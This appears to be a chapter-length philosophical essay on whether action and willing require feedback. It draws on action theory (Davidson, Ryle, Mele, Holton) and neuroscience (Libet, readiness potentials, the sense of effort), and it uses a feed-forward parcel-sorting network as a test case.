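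But feedback cannot exclude some deviant cases. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. He has not killed the victim intentionally, as he would have if the bullet had hit. He could not correct anything after firing in either case, so the difference cannot lie in feedback. Mele and Paul Moser's 1994 analysis requires, roughly, that events take the course the agent had reason to expect, or that the success show a reliable skill. The killing by the pigs meets neither condition. A good marksman could meet both without correcting anything after he pulls the trigger, although Mele and Moser also require that a plan guide what he does.

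### Darts and keystrokes

Firing a gun and throwing a dart are ballistic actions, which the agent cannot correct after a certain point. A dart travels a little over two metres to the board in less than half a second, and the player cannot change its course on the way. Someone who thinks action requires guidance could say that the throw is only the movement of the arm, and that the player guides this movement.

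A fast keystroke leaves less room for this answer. A typist working at 100 words a minute hits a key about every 0.12 seconds, and the finger is moving down for only part of that time. Corrections based on sight usually take a tenth of a second or more. The psychologist Karl Lashley made a similar point in 1951 about pianists, whose fingers may make sixteen strokes a second. Reflexes in the spinal cord are quicker, but they cannot correct a finger that is heading for the wrong key. The brain may also check a command against a prediction of its result before any signal arrives from the finger. This internal loop could catch a wrong command, but it could not detect that someone had just nudged the keyboard. It would be strange to have to know whether the brain makes this check before saying that the typist pressed the key.

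Frankfurt required only the capacity to intervene. The coasting driver keeps that capacity all the way down the hill, but the typist has lost it by the time her finger is moving. She could have held back beforehand, but so could a feed-forward system with a second input that blocks the first. She can also press "delete" afterwards, which would make her typing of the whole sentence a guided action, but not the single keystroke. She would still have pressed the key if she had fainted as it went down and so been unable to delete the letter.

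Another reply is that the feedback loop runs across many throws. A player whose dart lands low aims higher next time, and most skill comes from such corrections. This is surely how people learn to throw well. But someone can throw a dart deliberately the first time she picks one up, and also on the last throw of her life, when no later throw can benefit. And if past corrections are enough, a network frozen after training has them too.

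It is simpler to accept that these are actions, and that an action does not need feedback while it is happening. Everything the standard theory requires can be in place before the finger moves. It may still be true that every agent needs feedback at some time, even if no particular action does. The typist who does not check this keystroke can still look at the screen, so her case does not show that something could be an agent if it could never find out the result of anything it did.

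### Perceptions, cars and trees

Some theorists hold that having a purpose just is controlling something by feedback. One of them, William Powers, argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that organisms vary their behaviour to keep their perceptions at a reference value. Psychologists, by contrast, often treat perception as the input and behaviour as the output. In 1978 Powers complained that the arguments about inner purposes, including his own, had all been qualitative and had settled nothing.

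Cruise control, which Cziko also uses to explain purposeful behaviour, shows what Powers meant. On a hilly road the throttle keeps moving while the speed hardly changes, so someone who recorded only the throttle would miss that the system is holding the speed steady. Strictly speaking, the system controls its reading of the speed. If the speedometer reads five miles per hour too high, a car set for 65 will settle at about 60, and the system will register no error. In living things, Powers thought, higher loops set the reference values for lower ones. A driver who wants to stay in her lane adjusts how far she wants the wheel to turn, and that adjusts how hard her muscles pull.

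Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, likewise describes organisms as collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. He adds that linear causation, in which causes come before their effects, does not apply to such systems. Taken literally, this goes too far, because each step in the loop still follows the one before it. The car, for example, slows down before the throttle opens. Von Glasersfeld quotes a more careful statement, that purposive activity involves "only a special organization of ordinary causal processes".

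Powers's theory fits steering better than darts. Once a player has thrown a dart, she can't bring what she sees into line with what she wants to see. At most, she controls where her darts land over an evening. The theory therefore explains the purpose of the evening's play more easily than the purpose of a single throw, so it too supports a claim about agents more than a claim about each of their actions.

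In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint suggests that an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings tend towards a target state across a wide variety of environments. If engineers know a car's exact route and nothing else is on the road, they can program every turn in advance. But if there are other vehicles in unknown positions, the car has to respond to what its sensors detect.

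The rule a system responds by can be feed-forward, like the cruise controller's. Flint gives the example of a car that moves a little to the left whenever another vehicle comes too close on its right. More sophisticated cars simulate many possible plans and search for a good one, which is a second feedback loop inside the first. Flint does not treat the second loop as necessary for sophisticated behaviour. Trees regrow lost limbs and grow roots towards new sources of water, as far as anyone knows without any internal search.

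Some systems sense their surroundings once and then act without checking again, which places them between the car with programmed turns and the car that keeps responding to traffic. A snake can strike at a frog on its left or its right, and the parcel sorter deals correctly with thousands of different parcels. Both are plastic in Tugby's sense, but neither is persistent once its strike or push has begun. A system can therefore cope with varied environments without feedback. It needs feedback when something may go wrong that it could not have detected before it acted.

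These arguments support the claim that pursuing a goal in the face of obstacles requires a feedback loop through the world, but not that doing one thing for a purpose does. Frankfurt's driver, the thermostat and Flint's car all receive information about results from outside themselves, and none needs an internal loop to receive it. The arguments do not require a self-model. They do not require memory either, because a stateless function can complete the loop.

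A loop through the world also depends on a system's surroundings. Suppose the parcel sorter's network has learned to hold back whenever a picture shows a jammed chute. If the camera's view includes the chutes, the network's pushes affect its later pictures, and it stops pushing parcels into a jam. If someone turns the camera to show only the belt, the loop is gone, although the network is unchanged. Anyone who makes this loop a condition of agency has to accept that the same network could be part of an agent in one warehouse and not in another.

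## Are there acts of will?

The typist in the previous section pressed her key too quickly to correct the movement on the way. Volitionists trace every bodily action to an act of willing, or volition, which they regard as an action in its own right. They would say that the typist's volition began before her finger moved. Carl Ginet, Hugh McCann and E. J. Lowe have defended versions of this view.

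Like the standard theory of action, volitionism explains an action by something mental that causes the movement. In the standard theory these causes are desires and intentions, which are states a person is in, whereas a volition is something she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, volitionists hold that a volition is an act because of its own nature, not because of what caused it, and that nothing causes it. Ginet thought people can recognise this nature in experience. For example, saying a word silently to herself feels to a person like something she does, but having the word pop into her head does not.

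### Trying

One reason to believe in volitions is that people sometimes seem to do something even when their body does not move. In 1890 William James described a patient who had lost feeling in his limbs. If the doctor blindfolded him and held a limb still while he meant to move it, the patient did not notice and thought it had moved. He had apparently done something, even though the limb had not moved.

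Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby, who both published books on action in 1980, would say that he tried to move it. They argue that people try whenever they act, even when the action is easy. Suppose a woman goes out to start her car, and a neighbour who wrongly believes that the battery is flat says she is going to try to start it. The engine starts at once. The neighbour was still right that she would try, and since his belief had no effect on her, she would have tried without it. It sounds odd to say that someone tried to start a car that started immediately. One explanation, based on Paul Grice's work on conversation, is that the remark suggests some difficulty and so can be misleading even if it is true.

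Hornsby concluded that every action is an event of trying, which happens inside the body and causes it to move. A trying can have ordinary causes, so her view is easier to combine with the standard theory than volitionism is.

The argument about trying does not require feedback. James's patient tried to move his limb although no information about the result reached him. A parcel sorter that pushes against a jammed chute gets no such information either, but it is less clear that it is trying to deliver the parcel. The neighbour knew what the woman wanted, so he could say that she would try. If the sorter cannot try, that is because trying requires an aim, and it is disputed whether the sorter has the desires that would give it one.

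### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle attacked volitions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He remarked that nobody ever reports how many acts of will he performed before lunch, or whether they were quick or slow. His best-known argument goes roughly like this:

1. A movement is voluntary only if an act of will causes it.
2. Acts of will are things that people do, so they too must be either voluntary or involuntary.
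3. If an act of will is involuntary, it cannot make the resulting movement voluntary.
4. If it is voluntary, an earlier act of will must have caused it.
5. That earlier act must be voluntary too, so it needs a still earlier one, and so on without end.
6. Nobody performs endlessly many acts of will before moving a finger, so acts of will cannot be what makes movements voluntary.

Volitionists reject step 4 because they think only movements need a volition to make them acts. An arm can go up without its owner raising it, but nobody can will something without being active, so a volition does not need another volition behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that Ryle's objection arguably begs the question.

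This reply stops the regress but does not explain how agents control their volitions. Suppose a woman on a railway platform has an uncaused volition to push a stranger. Volitionists would count it as her act, but they cannot point to anything she did to bring it about, or anything about her that could have prevented it. Critics such as Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke object that she is merely the person in whom the volition occurs. Most contemporary philosophers also assume that brain events realise volitions, and no brain event seems to be entirely uncaused.

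Volitionism holds that volitions have no causes, so it excludes the parcel sorter, in which each photograph causes everything that happens in the network. It also excludes the heater with a thermometer and every other machine that works by ordinary causes, however many feedback loops it contains. If a volitionist gave up that premise and relied on Ginet's point about experience, a system would need experiences to act. Feedback alone would not provide them, and the theory gives no reason to think that a system without feedback could not have them.

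### Agents as causes

Other philosophers trace actions to the agent herself. According to the theory of agent-causation, a person who raises her arm causes something to happen, and her role as the cause cannot be reduced to that of any event inside her, such as the onset of a desire. Defenders include Roderick Chisholm, O'Connor, and Richard Taylor, who had earlier criticised the cyberneticists' account of purpose.

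C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that causation by an agent, rather than by events, leaves the timing of actions unexplained. A woman who gets out of bed at ten past seven existed all night, so her existence cannot explain why she got up then. If something about her changed at ten past seven, the change looks like the cause. Clarke raises a related problem. Things have their causal powers because of their properties, as a stone can break a window because it is hard and heavy. Once we specify which of the agent's properties matter, causation by the agent may turn out to be causation by events.

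In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward holds that agents have two-way powers, which they can either exercise or refrain from exercising at the moment of action. Acid, by contrast, dissolves zinc whenever the two meet in the right conditions. Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers. She concludes that there could be no actions at all in a world where earlier events fixed everything that happens.

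A sorter that receives a particular photograph can only push left, so its power is like the acid's. Steward's premise is that an agent could refrain even if everything before that moment were the same. This excludes the sorter, along with deterministic feedback systems. A later section discusses whether anyone needs alternatives in this strong sense. In a weaker sense, an agent can refrain if she would have done so given a reason to. A feed-forward system with an input that can block its action can refrain in roughly that sense.

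Agent-causation alone has less definite consequences for machines. If any lasting thing can be a cause, then the sorter causes parcels to move. Defenders who want to exclude the sorter have to say that its parts do all the causing, while a person's parts do not. That claim is about whether a whole can have powers beyond those of its parts, and adding a sensor to the chute would not settle it.

### Making up one's mind

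Alfred Mele gives a more modest account of one kind of mental action, deciding. For Mele, to decide is to form an intention in order to settle a practical question, such as whether to accept a job. Someone who unlocks her office every morning intends to unlock it, but usually has not decided to, because she was never in doubt about it.

This account faces a puzzle like Ryle's. Under the standard theory, deciding to accept the job would be an intentional action only if the person already intended to decide to accept it. But then she would seem to have made up her mind before she decided. Mele replies that she only needs to intend to settle the question. In Davidson's terms, her decision is intentional under the description "making up her mind", though not under "deciding to accept the job". Deciding can then be an act of the mind with ordinary causes, and explaining it doesn't require uncaused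 volitions.

Mele's account of deciding requires an intention to settle a question, which the sorter presumably lacks. Its feed-forward network may still do something that resembles settling one, since activity in early layers may partly favour both chutes before the last layer selects one. A stateless map could at most decide to do something straight away. It would need a memory, though not a loop, to keep an intention or to stay undecided from one input to the next.

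### A cybernetic theory of will

For two thousand years, philosophers argued about whether reason governs the will or the will governs reason. Gotthard Günther, in *Cognition and Volition*, a paper that grew out of a 1971 cybernetics conference, held that reason and will are two aspects of one activity, because thinking requires a will to think and willing requires some idea of what to aim at. He distinguished them by the direction of influence. In cognition, the surroundings determine what happens in the subject, since people can only recognise what is there, while in volition the subject determines what happens in the surroundings.

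Günther illustrated volition with the medieval story of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two equally attractive bundles of hay. The ass will still eat, because, Günther thought, a living system's own organisation forces it to act in such a situation. So volition adds an ordering of the options that the world has not supplied. Günther considered an act of will "as causally determined as an avalanche", but he thought that its causes, unlike an avalanche's, pass through the subject's image of the world.

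Guenther describes this as a feedback loop from the environment through the subject and back. Simon (2016), in *Gotthard Guenther's Claim for a Cybernetics of Volition*, reads him the same way, with cognition running from the environment to the subject and volition from the subject to the environment. But feedback in the engineering sense also requires the changed surroundings to affect what the subject does next, and the argument about the ass doesn't use this step. The ass only has to perceive two bundles and walk to one. A feed-forward system with a rule to go left whenever two options tie would do the same, and its own organisation would force it to.

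Feed-forward systems might still fail Günther's test if they could not have an image of the world. He thought the computers of his day were unaware of the difference between their own processes and the things those processes referred to. He blamed this on the lack of a theory of subjectivity, not on a lack of feedback.

Günther wanted a new logic to supply the beginnings of such a theory. Part of this logic is a table for three values in which the preferences run in a circle, with 3 preferred to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to 3. He called such an order heterarchical, a term he took from Warren McCulloch. Circular preferences do not require a loop in the wiring, because the table gives one fixed answer for each of nine pairs of values, so a stateless map could compute it. Günther says he describes the calculus only in the most abstract terms, and he does not show how it would produce a decision. He offers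 a way to think of willing as caused, but he does not show that it needs feedback.

### When nothing says when to move

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) gave six people a choice much like that of Buridan's ass, except that the options were moments in time. The subjects flexed a hand or finger whenever they felt like it, and nothing around them favoured one moment over another. Each subject watched a spot circling a clock face and afterwards reported where it had been when the urge to move first appeared. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage that precedes such movements. This build-up is hard to see in a single recording, so the researchers averaged over series of 40 movements.

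The build-up began about half a second before the movement, while subjects placed the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, although he thought people could still veto the movement in the remaining time. If the urge is the volition, the result suggests that volitions have causes in the brain. But *The performance of mind* points out that the subjects had consciously formed the intention to move before the build-up started, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. In Mele's terms, they had already settled whether to move, but not when.

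Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned whether the start of the build-up marks a decision at all. They proposed that the instruction to move at some point brings activity in the motor system close to a threshold, and that random fluctuations then carry it across. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, give the values from the 2012 model. If x is the level of activity, in arbitrary units, then

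change in x per second = 0.11 − 0.5x + noise,

and a movement starts when x reaches 0.298. Without the noise, x would settle at 0.22, where 0.5x equals 0.11, and the person would never move. The noise typically pushes x about 0.1 above or below that level, so sooner or later it crosses the threshold. Researchers who line up many such runs at the moment of crossing and average them will see a smooth rise, because the activity has to climb in order to cross. But activity also rises at other times and falls back without causing a movement.

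Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. The fitted model reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential in 14 subjects, with a correlation (r²) of 0.96. In another 150 trials per subject, they sometimes interrupted the wait with a click that meant "press now". If activity fluctuates all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. For the fastest third of responses, the voltage had been drifting in the direction of a readiness potential since well before the click, although subjects could not predict when the click would come.

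Random fluctuations may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip the wait for a target on a screen whenever they chose, and compared these skips with ones made on instruction. Brain recordings from different trials became more alike before the skips that people timed themselves. This suggests some consistent preparation, which pure noise would not obviously produce.

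People rarely flex a finger for no reason, so findings about the readiness potential might not apply to choices that matter. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 people, who chose between pairs of charities. In some blocks, pressing a key chose which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key the person pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. People took 2.3 seconds on average to make the choices that mattered and 1.0 second to make the arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent when it was arbitrary.

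Arbitrary choices produced a clear readiness potential and deliberate ones did not. In the last second before the key press, the voltage sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in 5 for deliberate ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared only the faster deliberators with the slower arbitrary choosers. Their first statistical test could not show that the potential was completely absent from deliberate choices, but an analysis with a later baseline gave moderate evidence of its absence. People who deliberately pressed a key for their preferred charity still acted, so the readiness potential is a poor candidate for a volition that begins every action.

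### Looking for the moment of willing

In Libet's clock experiments, people recall their urge to move after they have moved, and the movement may distort the memory. In newer experiments, researchers interrupt people before they move. Gavenas and colleagues had 24 students press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, unless they heard a tone, which meant they should hold still. After the tone, the students reported whether they had been preparing to move. They said yes on 27 per cent of these trials and no on 40 per cent, and on 24 per cent they pressed the key because they could no longer stop.

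A clear build-up preceded the tone only on trials where participants failed to stop. When they did stop, the recordings looked the same whether or not they reported preparing, and the data favoured no difference by about eleven to one. The researchers suggest that people may use brain activity just after the tone to judge whether they were preparing. Some earlier studies had linked the build-up to reported intentions, perhaps because they included trials on which it was already too late to stop.

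Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, found such a link in a more natural task. They asked 51 touch typists to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals, and occasionally interrupted them to ask whether they were about to type the next word. The typists became more likely than not to say yes about 1.1 seconds before the estimated start of that word in one experiment, and about 1.3 seconds before it in the other. In the 26 people with usable brain recordings, activity resembling a readiness potential was stronger before the interruptions at which they reported an intention.

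The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A typist who is searching for an animal has to find a word before she can type it, so when she says she was about to type, she may partly be reporting that she had found one. Huang and colleagues also found modest evidence that brain activity already favoured the hand that would have typed the first letter, which suggests that some of what people reported was preparation to move. Their timings are also less certain than Libet's, because the interruption prevented the movement, so they had to estimate when it would have happened.

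The experiments have not isolated a separate event of willing. In the accumulator model, the closest thing to one is the moment when activity crosses the threshold. Schurger and colleagues call this the "neural decision to move now" and compare it to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes, since the movement normally follows but can still be stopped. The crossing is a distinct event that sets off the movement, but it has causes, it need not coincide with any felt urge, and the person does not seem to perform it as a further action. A volitionist could still say that volitions exist and that scalp recordings fail to detect them. In that case, the recordings would not support volitionism either.

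The model contains an internal loop, since the level of activity at each moment depends on the level just before. With the values above, a fluctuation fades by half in about 1.4 seconds. But a network without cycles could produce nearly the same behaviour if it had its own source of noise. A chain of delays would carry the last several seconds of noise to a single neuron, which would give older noise less weight and cross its threshold at equally unpredictable times. A system can therefore start moving without an external trigger or feedback, although it needs a short memory to reproduce the slow build-up.

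## Where does the sense of effort come from, and does willing need it?

People may know willing best from the strain of doing something hard. The French philosopher Maine de Biran (1766–1824) built a theory of the self on this experience. He found proof of his own existence in effort, in which a person senses her will working against her body's resistance, rather than in thinking, as Descartes had. Horton (2025) explains in *Alienation and Self-Knowledge in Maine de Biran* that Biran counted thinking and even staying awake as efforts of this kind. He held that a child born unable to move any part of its body would have sensations but no consciousness of itself. According to Philosophy Now's *Maine de Biran*, he also traced the general idea of causality to effort, since people are causes whenever they make an effort.

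Sartre objected that nobody feels effort. He thought that someone who lifts a glass feels its heaviness, not her own exertion. Horton replies that people can at least sense that their movements do not just happen to them. But this does not settle whether they sense the command on its way to the muscles or its effects in the body. If they sense the effects, felt effort requires feedback.

### The command or the muscles?

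The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that people sense the command they send to their muscles. Some of his evidence came from patients with a paralysed eye muscle. When a patient whose right eye cannot turn outwards tries to look to the right, neither the eye nor the image on the retina moves, yet objects seem to fly to the right. Helmholtz concluded that people judge where their eyes are pointing by the effort of will they use to turn them. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, pointed to half-paralysed limbs. A weakened leg feels as if it were weighted with lead, although its muscles do no more work than before. Wundt attributed this to the stronger command the patient has to send, and called the sensation a feeling of innervation.

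William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, denied that people feel the commands sent to their muscles. When doctors test a patient who is trying to turn a paralysed eye to the right, they cover the healthy eye. But both eyes receive the same command, so the healthy eye turns all the way to the right behind its cover, and the patient could be feeling that movement. Similarly, patients who try to clench a paralysed fist often clench the other one without noticing. James also used a test from the neurologist David Ferrier, in which people hold out a forefinger and pretend to pull a trigger hard. They can feel a sense of exertion although the finger stays still. Ferrier noticed that people hold their breath and tighten their chests when they do this. If they keep breathing normally, he claimed, the feeling disappears.

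James thought that feeling the command would also be useless. When he decided to write "Peter" rather than "Paul", he thought of how the word would sound and look, and this was enough to select the right movements. He thought the sensations people expect also explain why they lift things carefully, and why they are startled when a box that looks light is full of sand.

James's most direct evidence came from a man whose arms had no feeling but could still move. Two researchers gave the man three stone bottles, which he could neither see nor hear. Two bottles weighed 250 grams each, and the third, full of mercury, weighed 1,850 grams. In two series of six trials, he always judged all three alike. James reasoned that the man had to send a stronger command to hold up the heavy bottle, and would have noticed the difference if people could feel their commands. But someone who cannot tell that a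 bottle is heavy has no reason to send a stronger command for it. The man may have braced his arm equally hard every time, in which case there was no difference in the commands to feel.

Ross shows in *Sensations of Innervation* that Wundt thought the skin, the muscles and the command all contribute to the sense of effort, though later psychologists remembered him as holding that it comes only from the command. Ross argues that later research has largely supported the view Wundt actually held.

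### A copy of the command

In 1950 the idea that we sense our own motor commands returned in a form that did not depend on introspection. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who studied flies, and Roger Sperry, who studied fish, proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called it an efference copy, and Sperry called it a corollary discharge.

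The copy helps explain why the world looks still when the eyes move. If someone turns her eyes 10 degrees to the right, the image shifts by 10 degrees on the retina, but the visual system has already used the copy to predict this shift. If she presses gently on the side of her eyeball, the image shifts without a command, and the scene appears to jump. If she tries to turn an eye that cannot move to the right, there is a command but no shift, so the scene should appear to move to the right, as Helmholtz's patients reported.

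Complete paralysis does not seem to have this effect. Ross cites studies in which people whose eye muscles had been fully paralysed with curare knew that they could not move their eyes and saw no illusory movement. Helmholtz's patients may have been only partly paralysed. Similarly, in a 1948 study of 300 cases of phantom limbs, the missing limb seemed to move only if some muscles in the stump contracted. The command alone is therefore probably not enough to make people feel that they have moved.

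The evidence for the command's role is stronger for the feeling of effort than for the feeling of movement. Several later studies, including some in which researchers temporarily weakened healthy muscles, confirmed that weakened limbs make objects feel heavier. But the nervous system could use an efference copy without the person feeling anything. Ross thinks introspection cannot settle whether people feel the command itself, because their reports differ.

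### Blocking the signals from the muscles

People who have lost feeling in their bodies can show what motor commands achieve without feedback. A man known as IW lost his sense of touch and position below the neck at 19, although his motor nerves still worked. At first he could not control his movements, but he learned to by watching his limbs and planning each movement. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he has to think even about sitting. A head cold can send him to bed. Another patient, GO, could press with his thumb at different strengths when asked, but *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* reports that he could no longer manage such tasks after about 30 seconds without seeing his hand. Both men could send the right kind of commands, and GO could grade their strength, but these tests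 measured how well the men controlled their movements, not how much effort they felt.

Researchers have used anaesthetics to test whether the feeling of effort comes from the muscles. An epidural injection blocks signals from the leg muscles to the brain, so exercise should feel easier if the feeling depends on those signals. Bermúdez and Massin, in *Efforts and their Feelings*, report that exercise does not feel easier. Ratings of effort still rise as people work harder, as long as researchers ask about effort separately from sensations such as fatigue. Bergevin, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacological Blockade of Muscle Afferents and Perception of Effort*, combined the results of such experiments. They found that blocking the signals did not lower ratings of effort in the studies that separated effort from other sensations, and concluded that the feeling of effort does not come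 from these signals.

Some results seem to contradict this. *Lactic acidosis*, a review of research on exercise, describes experiments in which an injection of fentanyl near the spinal cord blocked the thinner nerve fibres from the muscles. After the injection, people who repeatedly tensed their thigh muscles as hard as they could reported a smaller rise in exertion, although their strength declined as much as it did without the drug. In a five-kilometre cycling trial, the drug lowered ratings of exertion early on but not at the end. The questions people were asked may explain part of the conflict between results. *Delaying task failure in high-intensity exercise* points out that broad ratings of exertion can include pain and discomfort, which depend on signals from the muscles. It also cites a study of people bending their elbows, in which ratings of effort rose and fell with the strength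 of the brain activity that accompanies movement.

The body may still affect how the brain estimates effort. In *Feeling the force*, people produced a force with several fingers while a glove dulled sensation in one of them. They pressed harder with that finger, apparently because the brain underestimated how hard the finger was working. Scientists still disagree about the details, but the anaesthetic studies are strong evidence against James's claim that the whole feeling comes from the muscles. The sense of physical effort seems to depend mainly on the command to the muscles, which the brain sends before it gets any feedback.

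### James on getting out of bed

James did not think the effort of willing was muscular, so he could have been wrong about muscles and still right about the will. His account starts with what he called ideo-motor action, in which the idea of a movement tends to produce that movement unless another idea blocks it. Someone notices dust on her sleeve while talking and brushes it off without deciding to. On a freezing morning, a man may lie in bed for an hour telling himself to get up, while the thought of the cold blocks the thought of rising. Then he starts thinking about the day ahead, forgets the cold for a moment, and finds that he has got up. The idea of getting up took effect once nothing opposed it, without a stronger command from him.

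James believed that willing takes effort when the idea a person ought to act on is the weaker one. A drinker with a glass in front of him can tell himself that it is Christmas, that somebody has already poured the drink, or that it is just this once. He avoids the thought that this is what being a drunkard consists of. If he can keep that thought in mind, he will probably refuse the drink. His effort goes into holding his attention on the thought, and the refusal follows easily. James added that a person sometimes also has to consent to an idea that does not have her full attention, and admitted he could not analyse this consent further.

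On James's account, willing does not require feedback about its results. He wrote that his willing to sneeze was just as genuine as his willing to write, although he wrote and did not sneeze. But he thought that willing depends on past feedback. In his view, the idea of a movement is a memory of what it was like, so people must make each kind of movement involuntarily, as a small child does when startled by a train, before they can make it at will. A creature that had never received feedback could not will anything. Dretske's theory similarly requires feedback while a system is learning but not while it is acting.

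James also thought that the great majority of decisions take no effort. Often people decide because the reasons clearly favor one option, or because they tire of hesitating and go along with some accident. They feel effort mainly when they keep both options in mind and know what they are giving up. James suspected that people overestimate how often this happens, because while deliberating they think about how hard it would be to decide at once, and later they misremember this as effort they made.

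### Electrical stimulation and determination

A feeling of determination can also occur when there is nothing to decide. Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, studied two people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. When the researchers passed a current through part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each half of the brain, both patients expected a challenge and felt determined to overcome it. One compared it to getting ready to drive through a storm, according to Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013). Live Science's *Human Perseverance Linked to Brain Region* reports that their heart rates rose slightly, and that neither felt anything like this when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current.

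Two patients are very few, but Parvizi's group has since studied many more. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and a neighbouring region in 63 people. In the part that roughly matches the 2013 location, stimulating 71 per cent of the sites on the left and 58 per cent on the right changed what people felt. Many of these changes were simple sensations or movements. About 13 per cent of all 660 sites produced more complex bodily experiences, a category in which the researchers include the will to persevere and sensations such as floating in space. They now describe the earlier patients' experience as a sense of foreboding and a feeling of being able to face what was coming, with changes in heart rate and sensations in the chest and neck.

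This description makes it harder to tell whether the current produced determination directly or produced bodily changes that the patients experienced as determination. James had considered whether the feeling of inner activity is nothing but tension in the brow, throat and chest, but found that view too extreme. Either way, the patients had the feeling of persevering when they had no storm to drive through and had not resolved to do anything, so the feeling is not sufficient for willing.

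### What does concentration cost?

National Geographic quotes a scientist who saw a resemblance between the patients' reports and a theory that the cingulate cortex weighs whether an action is worth the effort. In his view, the foreboding corresponded to the cost of exerting control and the determination to a commitment to exert it, although he urged caution. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published a theory of this kind in 2013. By control they mean what it takes to concentrate or to override a habit. In its simplest form, the theory is

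expected value of control = chance of success × reward − cost of control.

Suppose someone is looking for a mistake in a column of figures. With weak control she finds it half the time, at a cost of 1. With strong control she finds it 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of 3. If finding the mistake brings a reward of 10, strong control is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and weak control 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so she should concentrate hard. If the reward is 4, strong control is worth only 0.6 and weak control 1. The extra concentration adds 40 percentage points to her chance of success and 2 to her cost, so it is worthwhile only when the reward is above 5.

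The formula does not explain why concentrating has a cost. Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that it is an opportunity cost, the value of the next-best thing a person could be doing. If reading a novel is worth 8 to someone and going for a swim is worth 5, reading has an opportunity cost of 5. If a friend invites her to a dinner worth 7, the cost rises to 7, and the novel should start to feel like harder work even though the text has not changed. In this theory, the feeling of effort reflects that cost and prompts people to stop when something better becomes available.

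Bermúdez and Massin object to this view that people have to estimate the costs of things they are not yet doing in order to choose well, but feel effort only while they are doing something. They also describe a different explanation, in which the feeling protects people from concentrating too narrowly. Someone absorbed in a sudoku, for example, might miss the smell of gas from the kitchen. Szekely and Michael (2021), in *The Sense of Effort*, propose more generally that the feeling results from using rules of thumb to weigh the present and expected costs of mental effort against its benefits. These theories give the feeling a useful function, but they do not show that only a feeling could perform it, since a calculator could subtract costs from benefits without feeling anything.

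### Willpower and effortless action

Richard Holton connects effort with the will more closely. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand temptations they expect to face. Willpower is the ability to stick to them, largely by refusing to reopen the question. The woman from the first section who gave up smoking on Sunday would use it on Wednesday by not asking herself again whether one cigarette matters. Holton thinks this takes effort, and that it cannot just be the stronger desire winning, because a person who followed her strongest desire would not have to struggle.

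Holton also compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use. He relied on research into "ego depletion", in which people who had just controlled themselves in one task did worse on a second. Bermúdez and Massin write that researchers now largely regard this programme as a failure. In a test published in 2021, 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants found an effect close to zero. In some studies, people who had supposedly used up their willpower did better when given an extra incentive, which would be surprising if they had run out of something. Holton can give up the muscle comparison and keep his account of resolutions, because resisting temptation can take effort without draining a supply.

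It is less clear what that effort is. Bermúdez and Massin point out that an effort differs from the feeling of effort, just as a stone differs from the feeling of a stone. Most theories treat an effort as something a person does to reach a goal. Massin, in *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, favours defining it as exerting a force against a resistance. This works well for lifting a suitcase, but a child finds the suitcase harder to lift than an adult does, even though both need the same force. It is also unclear what force someone exerts when she resists a cigarette. Other theorists define effort as whatever brings a person's performance closer to the best she can do, as when a runner who could reach 20 kilometres an hour speeds up from 10 to 15. But trying harder does not always improve performance, and athletes sometimes do worse when they start to control a well-practised movement deliberately.

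Bermúdez argues in *What is the feeling of effort about?* that the feeling of effort is the same in mental and bodily actions, and that it represents what an action demands of the person. He defines efforts as actions that come with this feeling. That would explain why thinking hard and pushing hard both count as efforts. But the definition also implies that if a man carries a heavy bag home and only starts to feel the strain after 90 seconds, he makes no effort until then. A defender could say that the walk becomes an effort when he feels the strain and carries on anyway. It seems more natural to say that he was making an effort from the start and noticed it later.

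If effort is an activity, as Massin thinks, perhaps every bodily action involves a little of it, since even lifting a finger requires some force. If effort is a feeling or a felt cost, most actions are effortless but still voluntary. A typist, for example, means to press a key even when pressing it involves no strain. Holding to a decision does not always require felt effort either. A former smoker may turn down a cigarette without any struggle a year after quitting, and nobody would conclude that she had lost her will. Effort is evidence that a person can hold to a decision when something opposes it, but people can have this ability when they aren't using it.

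### What would a feed-forward system lack?

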